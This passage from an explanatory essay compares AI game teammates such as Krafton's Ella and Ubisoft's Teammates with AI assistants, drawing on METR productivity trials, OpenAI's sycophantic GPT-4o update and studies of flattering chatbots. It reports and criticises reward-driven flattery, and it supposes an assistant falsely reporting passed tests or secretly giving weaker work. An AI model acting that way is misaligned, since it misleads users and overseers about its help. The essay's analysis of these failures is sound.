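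She still made mistakes that players could notice. All Things How's *PUBG Ally Duo*, an unsigned guide to the test, reports that she marked an enemy more than 200 metres away through trees, then insisted that there were no enemies in sight when several were clearly visible. She also said that a care package, a crate of rare equipment, was gone when it was still there. Another time, she stood without firing while an enemy shot at point-blank range. The guide doesn't say how often these mistakes happened, but its examples are specific enough to compare with Krafton's design.

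Fetching facts from the game doesn't prevent the first mistake if the model fetches the wrong ones. The behaviour tree might mark distant enemies while the model reads a report that lists only those close by. Both would be working as intended, but the player would hear Ella contradict herself. This is only a guess at the cause, but Krafton knew that speech and action could conflict. In Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, its chief AI officer, Kangwook Lee, describes preventing such conflicts as the hardest technical problem.

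Slow language processing probably did not cause her failure to shoot, because Krafton gave immediate combat responses to the behaviour tree so that they would never have to wait for the model. The fault may have been in the tree, or an earlier order may still have been stopping her from firing, so improving her conversation would not necessarily have improved her shooting.

Ella's knowledge of the game also predated an earlier update, so she might lack information about some newer equipment. *PUBG* changes regularly, and any change to its weapons or items can make some of her training out of date.

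### What fluent speech leads players to expect

Players soon learn how little a character with twenty recorded lines understands. Ella can answer questions no designer scripted, so players have good reason to think she understands the situation and will act on what she says. This makes her failures in play more noticeable. Miyamoto had a similar worry about giving Navi cleverer hints.

Her speech can also change what the player does. All Things How describes Ella announcing when she is covering the player. Suppose a player who crosses a field survives 90% of the time with cover and 50% without it. Walking round the field is slower, but the player survives 85% of the time. If Ella's "I'm covering you" is true 80% of the time, a player who believes her and crosses survives 82% of the time, which is worse than walking round. Her announcement has to be true at least 87.5% of the time for crossing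 to be as safe. A silent bot that covered the player just as often would do less harm, because it wouldn't encourage anyone to cross.

Ella's talking can burden players even when everything she says is true. *PUBG* players listen for footsteps and distant shots, and TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* warns that her chatter could cover these sounds or distract players. Its writer, who had only seen a demonstration video, found her "painfully artificial" and close to sycophantic. Praise can be a reward, as Alyx's was, but players can't judge how well they are doing if an ally praises everything they do.

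TechRadar found the general reaction more mystified or scathing than curious, though many online commenters may also have judged Ella by the video. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, gave a more positive account to investors on 29 July. According to 문 (2026), in *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"*, he said that people had responded well to Ella's quality and how fun she was, and that the company was working on an upgraded version and considering whether it could make money from her. Both accounts could be accurate, since people who tried the mode may have liked her more than people who watched a trailer. But Kim gave no figures, and he was speaking on an earnings call.

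### Forty thousand matches in internet cafes

Before the public test, Krafton rented entire internet cafes and recruited more than 1,000 *PUBG* players, who played about 40,000 matches with Ella. They averaged around 40 matches each, enough for much of the novelty to wear off. Krafton kept installing improved versions of Ella during this period.

Krafton had devised a score for how good a teammate each version was, combining measures of its conversation and its actions. Lee told Inven Global that testers ranked the versions very differently from the score. So the team kept changing how much each measure counted until the score matched what testers valued.

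Suppose version A scores 9 for its actions and 5 for its conversation, while version B scores 6 and 8. If actions count for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.8 to 6.6. If testers prefer B, the team can make conversation count for 70% instead, and B wins by 7.4 to 6.2. The new score predicts testers' opinions better, but it doesn't show that B helps them more. Krafton may find predicting opinions sufficient, since Kim and Son define a good teammate as one that "players feel is useful, timely, and reliable", which is close to a definition of perceived help.

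The company also ran A/B tests, in which different players get different versions, and asked players for ratings and comments. It used automated checks to test whether each version used its tools properly and did what it said it was doing. These methods can show which version players prefer and catch some of its mistakes, but a version that passes every check can still be of little use in a fight.

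The developers didn't want Ella to be as strong as possible anyway. 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, quotes Seong Jun-sik, who runs Krafton's research on AI for games, as saying that users dislike bots that play too well. He wanted a humanlike character that people would choose as a partner, and the team was considering skill levels from a mere substitute up to a match for a human. In the test mode, Ella also can't win alone because she leaves the match when the player dies, whereas a human partner could play on.

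Kim spoke about the project on 10 November 2026. According to its abstract, AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) was to cover lessons from training, evaluation with real players and the live release. The abstract includes no results.

### Remembering a favourite rifle

Some of the most favourable comments in Krafton's playtests were about Ella's memory. One player asked her to look out for a Beryl, an assault rifle, and from the next match she started finding it without being asked. Another told her their name once and heard her use it in the following match. Kim and Son say such moments made players treat her as a lasting teammate.

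Ella keeps a profile with the player's name, preferred weapons, favourite landing places and anything personal they have told her, along with a separate record of earlier matches. She uses this stored information when she finds the Beryl, and the model hasn't changed. Krafton told users that she doesn't learn or evolve by herself in real time. Remembering the rifle can still help, because it saves the player from asking again and may get them a weapon they use well.

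In *Coven of the Chicken Foot*, directed by Bruce Straley, the game director of *The Last of Us*, the player's companion appears to learn, but its developers built it by hand, without machine learning. Players can't see how an ally reached a decision and judge it by whether it responded to them, so this is a serious alternative to a language model.

A simple counter can sometimes create the same impression as Ella's memory. For example, an animal that watches the player ring bells to open doors could ignore the first two bells, study the third and ring the fourth by itself. It would seem to have learned the trick, although designers had built that behavior into the game. A counter could also track which rifle the player picks up most often, so that an ally can look for it.

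Designers can test every stage of such a trick, and they know the animal won't start ringing bells during an ambush. The trick also doesn't require an expensive graphics card. But designers have to think of the trick first. If a player wants the animal to stay away from bells, it can't respond unless somebody planned for that. Ella could understand the request, but she could obey it only if the game gave her a suitable action.

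Players loved Ellie, who had no language model. But her developers never had to let players ask her for whatever they liked, so her success doesn't show that language models add nothing.

### Ordering a squad by voice

Ubisoft had faced a version of this problem with the *Wildlands* squad, which could follow only a few orders. Its experimental shooter *Teammates*, revealed in November 2025, lets players direct two robotic companions by voice. GamesRadar+'s *Down 1,100 staff in 6 months, Ubisoft dumps its money* quotes Ubisoft's claim that the companions "adapt their behavior to each situation" and reveal distinct personalities. The project grew out of NEO NPC, an earlier Ubisoft experiment with characters who had backstories and could hold a conversation.

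Voice lets players phrase orders in many more ways, but it doesn't by itself add to what allies can do. Suppose a game has code for ten actions, such as hiding, throwing and opening, and each can apply to any of twenty objects. A language model might let the player request any of the 200 combinations in ordinary words, and link several into a plan. If the player asks for an eleventh action, such as digging a hole, the ally can't do it until a developer builds it.

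The wider choice also makes it harder to guarantee that an order will succeed. Ubisoft could guarantee a sync shot because it knew exactly what the player was ordering. An order like "Keep him busy until I get round the back" leaves the companion to decide who "him" refers to, what counts as busy and when to stop. An ally can ask what the player means, as POMCoP's could, but in a gunfight the player may not have time to answer.

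Ubisoft has sometimes described the technology modestly. Virginie Mosser, the narrative director of *Teammates*, called it "a tool first", according to Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Ubisoft announced that it had turned the team into a subsidiary called Motherbrain. Motherbrain is working on characters with memory and on AI game masters, which would manage large game worlds, and it may supply tools to developers outside Ubisoft. Ubisoft hasn't given a date for using the technology in a released game. The investment shows that Ubisoft expects players to want such allies, but it isn't evidence that the companions in *Teammates* helped anyone.

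### A partner who only talks

A language-model ally can help without controlling a character. In 404 Media's *I Replaced My Friends With AI*, the reporter Matthew Gault describes playing *Escape From Tarkov*, a punishing shooter in which players collect equipment and try to leave the map alive. His friends mostly refused to join him, so he tried Questie.AI, a paid service whose characters watch the player's screen and talk about the game. He chose a former soldier called Wolf.

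Wolf criticised Gault's armour, checked his ammunition and told him what to buy instead. It warned him not to get caught in doorways on a small map called Factory. He soon got caught in one, and Wolf compared him to a Christmas ham. Later, when he needed an electric drill, Wolf guided him round a shopping centre to the places where one might appear. Wolf made one noticeable mistake, deciding that he had chosen the wrong map because he had started in a forest.

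Gault could have found much of this help elsewhere. ChatGPT gave him the same advice about the drill, and many players keep a map open on a second screen. Wolf may have helped a lot compared with having no guide, but its main advantage over a website was that he didn't have to leave the game to look things up. He also enjoyed Wolf's jokes, and found playing with it better than playing alone and almost as good as playing with friends.

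His wife had a very different experience with the service in a difficult group battle in *Final Fantasy XIV*. It was confidently wrong about how the battle worked, and it praised her so often that she turned it off within minutes. An ally that relies on what its model learned in training may be useful in one game and misleading in another, and a beginner would have trouble telling which.

Gault stopped using Wolf too, because he liked it. He had strong views about using AI in his own life, and he worried that part of him wanted to continue. One reporter's reaction can't show how common this is, but a rating taken at the end of a match would miss this drawback or even count it as a success.

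### Has anyone measured the help?

Neither Krafton nor Ubisoft has published a comparison of players' results with and without these allies. In announcing the test, NVIDIA called Ella "highly adaptive" and said she works with players to win, but gave no win rates. Gault's account and the guide to Ally Duo describe particular moments when an ally helped or failed, which can't show its average effect.

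Win rates from Ally Duo alone would not show how much Ella helps players. A match has at most 64 participants, or 32 pairs. If all 32 pairs consist of a player and an Ella, the average player wins one match in 32, about 3.1%, however good Ella is, because improving her aim would also improve the aim of the 31 opposing Ellas. The mode also includes ordinary bots, so real players might win more often, but their average win rate would still be weak evidence of how much she helps.

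A fair test would put people with and without Ella into the same matches. Krafton could also give some players an Ella without the language model, to find out how much the talking and planning add to the behaviour tree. If players with this simpler version won 3.1% of the time, a test with 20,000 match results for each version would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3.6% with the full Ella, treating the results as independent. Krafton can fill internet cafes with testers, so it could run a test of this size.

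The comparison would also need to account for the load Ella puts on the player's computer. She shares a graphics card with the game, and although Krafton carefully schedules the two, any drop in frame rate could make aiming harder. Players in the group without her should therefore have the whole card for the game. Otherwise both groups would suffer the slowdown, and the comparison would not measure its effect.

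## What carries over to AI assistants

The comparison missing for Ella exists for AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks. Their users can misjudge how much help they are getting, much as players do.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed real jobs from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each job, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 jobs, averaging about two hours each.

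| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On these figures, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it, while the programmer believes it took about 80.

The programmers' forecasts of how long their jobs would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they were reasonably good at telling long jobs from short ones. But they did each job only once, so, like players who never repeat a fight without their ally, they couldn't see how it would have gone otherwise.

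The time that using AI took up was also easy to overlook. Screen recordings show that programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some found working with AI less tiring, which may have made it feel faster.

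The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues caution that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code could gain a lot. The trial is therefore narrow evidence of how useful AI was in early 2025, and weak evidence of how useful it is now. It is better evidence that skilled people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

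### When people refuse to work without it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Either figure could be due to chance, but METR thinks the real savings were probably larger.

This is because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

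Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts five of them to 40 minutes and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 1,000 minutes to 700, a saving of 30%. If the programmer leaves three of the five jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the other seven take 580 minutes with AI instead of 700, and the measured saving is only 17%.

Refusing to work without AI suggests that people believe it helps them a lot, and they may be right. But their refusal also prevents a comparison of their work with and without AI, which could show whether it does help.

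METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. People may use AI to build things they would otherwise not have bothered with. For instance, a researcher might get an interactive display of their data in a fraction of the usual time, but the project may hardly need one.

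METR suspects that even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, though they may have overcorrected or do work that AI helps with less. METR also looked at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

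AI has probably gone from slowing experienced programmers down to speeding them up. It is less clear whether their impressions of its effect on their speed have become more accurate, because METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared measured and perceived gains for the same people.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

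OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

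OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, but these did not measure flattery, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

Krafton deliberately adjusted its score for Ella until it agreed with testers' preferences, and OpenAI's new reward signal had a similar effect. A studio has achieved much of its goal if testers love an ally, but an assistant's good rating is worth much less if the advice was bad. Memory was among the features that Krafton's testers liked most in Ella, but OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

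Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's explanation to a good postmortem of an outage. It has some of the same weaknesses as a game studio's postmortem, since OpenAI was investigating itself, only a week after the release. OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment. But it explains in detail how good ratings led a developer to release something harmful, while most of the game postmortems describe successes.

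### Higher marks for worse advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested how flattery affects people who ask for advice. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as justified and other participants' actions as unjustified.

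People who talked to the flattering version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

The difference in ratings may overstate how much people like flattery, because the other version was a critic rather than a neutral adviser. Some participants may have rated the critic lower because they thought it was unfair, and they may have been right, since nobody knows who was at fault in their conflicts.

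Another of the experiments partly avoids this second problem. In it, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each then read an AI response that either sided with the writer or agreed with Reddit. The flattering response again got 9% higher ratings, even though it moved people further from the Reddit verdict. If that verdict was fair, people gave higher ratings to the worse advice.

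Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) covers the version of this research later published in *Science*, which had more than 2,400 participants. The participants rated the flattering and critical models as equally objective, perhaps because models seldom tell users outright that they are right. When someone asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

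Users may even hold honesty against an assistant. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports other experiments in which participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Praise from a game ally is usually safer than praise from an AI assistant, because the game tracks what the player has done. Alyx celebrates after the player has destroyed a strider. When a user tells an assistant about a quarrel, the assistant has only that user's account.

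### Choosing the moment

Game designers learned to time an ally's help carefully. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tested this with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can start something. Each of the 66 participants solved five puzzles under one of three arrangements:

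- No help.
- A button that summoned the AI for as many moves as the player wanted.
- A timer. Before each puzzle, the player chose how long they would have to be idle before the AI stepped in, and how many moves it would make.

Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost a cent for every second and five cents for every AI move. An AI move took up to a second, so it cost about as much as six seconds of the player's own thinking. The hardest puzzle needed at least 55 moves, so the money would have run out if the AI had made them all. Players kept a bonus based on what they had left, which gave them a reason to use help sparingly.

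Neither kind of help significantly improved how far people got with the puzzles. The timer group also finished with significantly less money than the group without help. The AI always played the shortest solution from the current position, but its help had almost no effect on people's progress and left them with less money, partly because of the prices the researchers had set.

On a seven-point scale, the timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 and the button group at 4.1. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The gap became statistically significant when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or how much progress they had made. They conclude that the way an assistant delivers help affects how users see it.

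That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They compared five ratings with three adjustments each, and only 4 of the 15 comparisons were significant. The timer may also have changed how often people used help, and adjusting for something the timer affected can create a misleading difference.

The players' pauses are more useful to a designer. Before pressing the help button, players typically paused longer than they did before about 92% of their other actions in the same puzzle. A long pause is therefore a reasonable sign that a player wants help, though some players who pause may be about to find the answer themselves.

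The group without help also described what help they would have liked. Of the 12 who planned their moves systematically, 10 wanted to ask for help when they needed it. Of the 9 who worked by trial and error, 5 preferred help that appeared after failed attempts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that no single rule for when to step in would suit everyone. Miyamoto had the same difficulty with Navi. One solution is to let users set the rule, as the timer allowed.

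### Good moves that look pointless

Hanabi players disliked partners whose moves made no sense to them, and some Rush Hour players had the same complaint. Five people in the button group and three in the timer group thought some of the AI's moves were random or pointless. One suspected the AI of choosing wrong moves "on purpose", as did a player in the hand-and-brain chess experiment.

These moves were part of the shortest solution. Freeing the red car sometimes requires moving another car away from where it will end up, and someone who can't see the rest of the plan may think this makes the position worse. If designers had trained the AI to avoid such moves, it would have looked more sensible but taken longer to solve the puzzle.

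Several participants, when asked what they disliked or wanted changed, said they wanted explanations of the AI's moves. One suggested a commentary so that the player could pick up where the AI left off. Assistants that use language can provide this, but the explanation has to match the real reason for the move. A made-up reason might reassure the player just as well, but it wouldn't help them take over.

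Predictability matters even more when users have to deal with the consequences of mistakes. Suppose an assistant fills in ten forms and gets two wrong, and checking a form takes five minutes. If it only makes mistakes on the two forms with foreign addresses, the user can find both errors in ten minutes. If the mistakes could be anywhere, the user has to check all ten forms, which takes 50 minutes. The assistant is right 80% of the time in both cases, but predictable mistakes save the user 40 minutes of checking.

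A game studio can reduce this burden by making an ally's action succeed every time, as Ubisoft did with the Magic Shot. Developers of AI assistants can rarely guarantee success, so users need to know where the assistant is likely to fail.

### Showing the work

Players often fail to credit help that they don't see, but METR's first trial gives a reason for caution about making an AI assistant's work as visible as possible. Programmers saw the AI's code appear on screen, while the time they spent checking and correcting it was spread over the whole job, so the AI's contribution was already easier to notice than the time it took up.

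Visible work is most useful when it helps the user check the result. Attig and colleagues used an experiment of this kind to test their questionnaires on a language model. They had 182 people check facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot:

| Version | What it did |
|---|---|
| Focused | Helped correct factual errors |
| Augmented | Did the same and added sources for its corrections |
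| Conflicted | Helped correct errors but also simplified the text without being asked |
| Failed | Didn't help with the facts but implied that it could correct spelling |

The sources in the second version show that the assistant has done some work, and a user who doubts a correction can check them. An assistant that only said it had "carefully checked every sentence" might seem just as diligent, but that claim wouldn't help the user find a mistake.

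After using each version, people filled in a questionnaire about how cooperative it had seemed. The statements in the questionnaire come from a theory about the qualities of a good partner in shared work, such as making its intentions clear, signalling problems, knowing its own limits and responding to guidance. Each statement begins with "I had the feeling that", because users often have to guess at these qualities from the chatbot's behaviour. Someone can therefore truthfully say they felt the chatbot knew its limits even if it did not.

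People who found a chatbot cooperative also tended to find it competent, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.78 for the four versions. They tended to find its answers useful too, but those correlations were lower, between 0.47 and 0.66. All these ratings were users' own opinions. To find out whether the versions that seemed cooperative helped more, researchers would need to count the errors left in each article and compare them with the errors left by people working alone.

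### Which part the user wants to keep

Valve kept Alyx out of most boss fights because players wanted to win them themselves. Some Rush Hour players felt similarly about their puzzles. One worried that hints "take away the satisfaction", and most of those who played without help said they would want small nudges from an AI.

People doing a job may want an assistant to do the work for them, whereas a game fight would be pointless if an ally won it for the player. Most people would be delighted to have their tax return completed for them, for example. One programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

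An assistant therefore can't assume that users want to do the interesting part themselves, or that they agree on which part is interesting. Someone learning to program may want a hint about a bug, while someone whose website has just gone down wants it fixed. Both might type "Why doesn't this work?" The assistant may need to ask which they want, since a wrong guess could spoil the exercise for the learner or delay the website's repair.

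The unwanted simplification in Attig's experiment is a milder version of the same problem. A user who asks for factual corrections hasn't given up control of the style. Even if the simpler text is better, they have to check changes they never asked for.

Game players are also more likely than users of assistants to want a partner. Of the 22 people who worked on Rush Hour puzzles without help, 17 said they would want AI to be a tool. One expected a teammate to be distracting, and another did not want it to "act like a human" by yelling at them about their performance. They were paid to solve short puzzles, so their answers may not apply to someone who uses the same assistant every day. But they suggest that the warmth players value in Ellie might not improve every assistant.

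### When faking it changes nothing

When a squadmate's Magic Shot misses, the guard still dies, because Ubisoft controls both characters. An assistant's developer does not control the user's bank, employer or body, so a bill that the assistant failed to pay stays unpaid even if the assistant reports having paid it.

A false report of success can leave the user worse off than having no assistant. Suppose someone asks an assistant to change a program and then run its tests. There is a 20% chance that the change contains a fault the tests would catch, and a fault that gets through will take the user five hours to deal with later. If the assistant admits that it hasn't run the tests, the user spends ten minutes running them. If it falsely reports that they passed, the user skips them and loses an average of an hour.

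Ellie's off-screen shots at nobody carried a similar risk for players. The Magic Shot was acceptable because the player got the promised result. An assistant can also take shortcuts if the user gets what was promised. Someone who asks for the distance from Paris to Rome probably doesn't care whether the assistant calculates it or looks it up, as long as the figure is right and the assistant doesn't lie about where it came from.

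Players have agreed to a fiction and to obstacles deliberately put in their way. Someone asking an assistant about a rash or a rental contract has agreed to neither. Some users do want a fiction, such as an interview rehearsal in which the assistant plays an unfriendly manager. They set up the pretence themselves and know when it ends, unlike someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion.

The same difference applies to making help weaker on purpose. Naughty Dog slowed Ellie's rate of fire so that players would have more enemies to fight. Suppose an assistant could write an excellent plan for a report but deliberately writes a mediocre one so that the user can feel proud of improving it. The user may assume the plan is the assistant's best work and submit a worse report. They didn't get the help they asked for, and they had no chance to object because they didn't know the assistant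 was holding back.

Openly limiting help is different because the user knows what is missing and can get it elsewhere. A student can ask for hints instead of answers, much as players of *The Last of Us Part II* can choose how often their allies kill enemies. An assistant can also decline part of a job and say which part, as a *Wildlands* squadmate does when he can't take a shot.

### What developers have promised

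Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, is stricter about staged help than any of these game studios were. Under it, Claude should not tell even white lies or create false impressions with technically true statements. If Claude holds back on a task, it should not pass off the weaker result as its best work. These rules apply to sincere statements, so Claude can still play a character when a user asks it to.

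The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance for its own sake. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who needs code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to learn would not be. This aim is more demanding than a high rating, because users may enjoy and return to an assistant they would, on reflection, rather depend on less.

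OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which includes honesty and transparency among its principles. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery before the April 2025 update, and OpenAI's expert testers knew the document well, but the company still released the flattering model. Outsiders can hold a developer to a published rule, but the rule has little effect on a model if training rewards the opposite and nobody checks whether the model follows it.

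OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when users' ratings look good. It also said it would add flattery tests to its release process. Naughty Dog had no comparable reason to overrule players who enjoyed its game, though it changed the allies when players complained.

### Tone and progress reports

Presentation still matters for assistants, because a person who stops reading after a harsh first sentence gets no benefit from the advice that follows. A doctor can break bad news gently without changing the diagnosis, and an assistant can tell someone kindly that their business plan won't work.

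Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that tone and flattery have separate effects. In the experiment with the four disputes, they also varied whether the AI's response sounded like a close friend or a machine. The friendlier style made no difference to whether people thought they were in the right, but siding with them made a large difference. So a developer may be able to remove the flattery and keep a warm tone. Style did have some effect on people's view of how moral the AI was, though, so a warm tone could lead people to trust an assistant's advice more than they should.

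Progress reports can also serve the same purpose as an ally's barks. "I've checked 40 of the 200 invoices and found two duplicates" shows that the assistant is working and lets the user look at the duplicates or stop the job. A progress bar that fills at a steady pace whatever the program is doing may be just as reassuring, but it would keep the user waiting even if the assistant were stuck on the 41st invoice.
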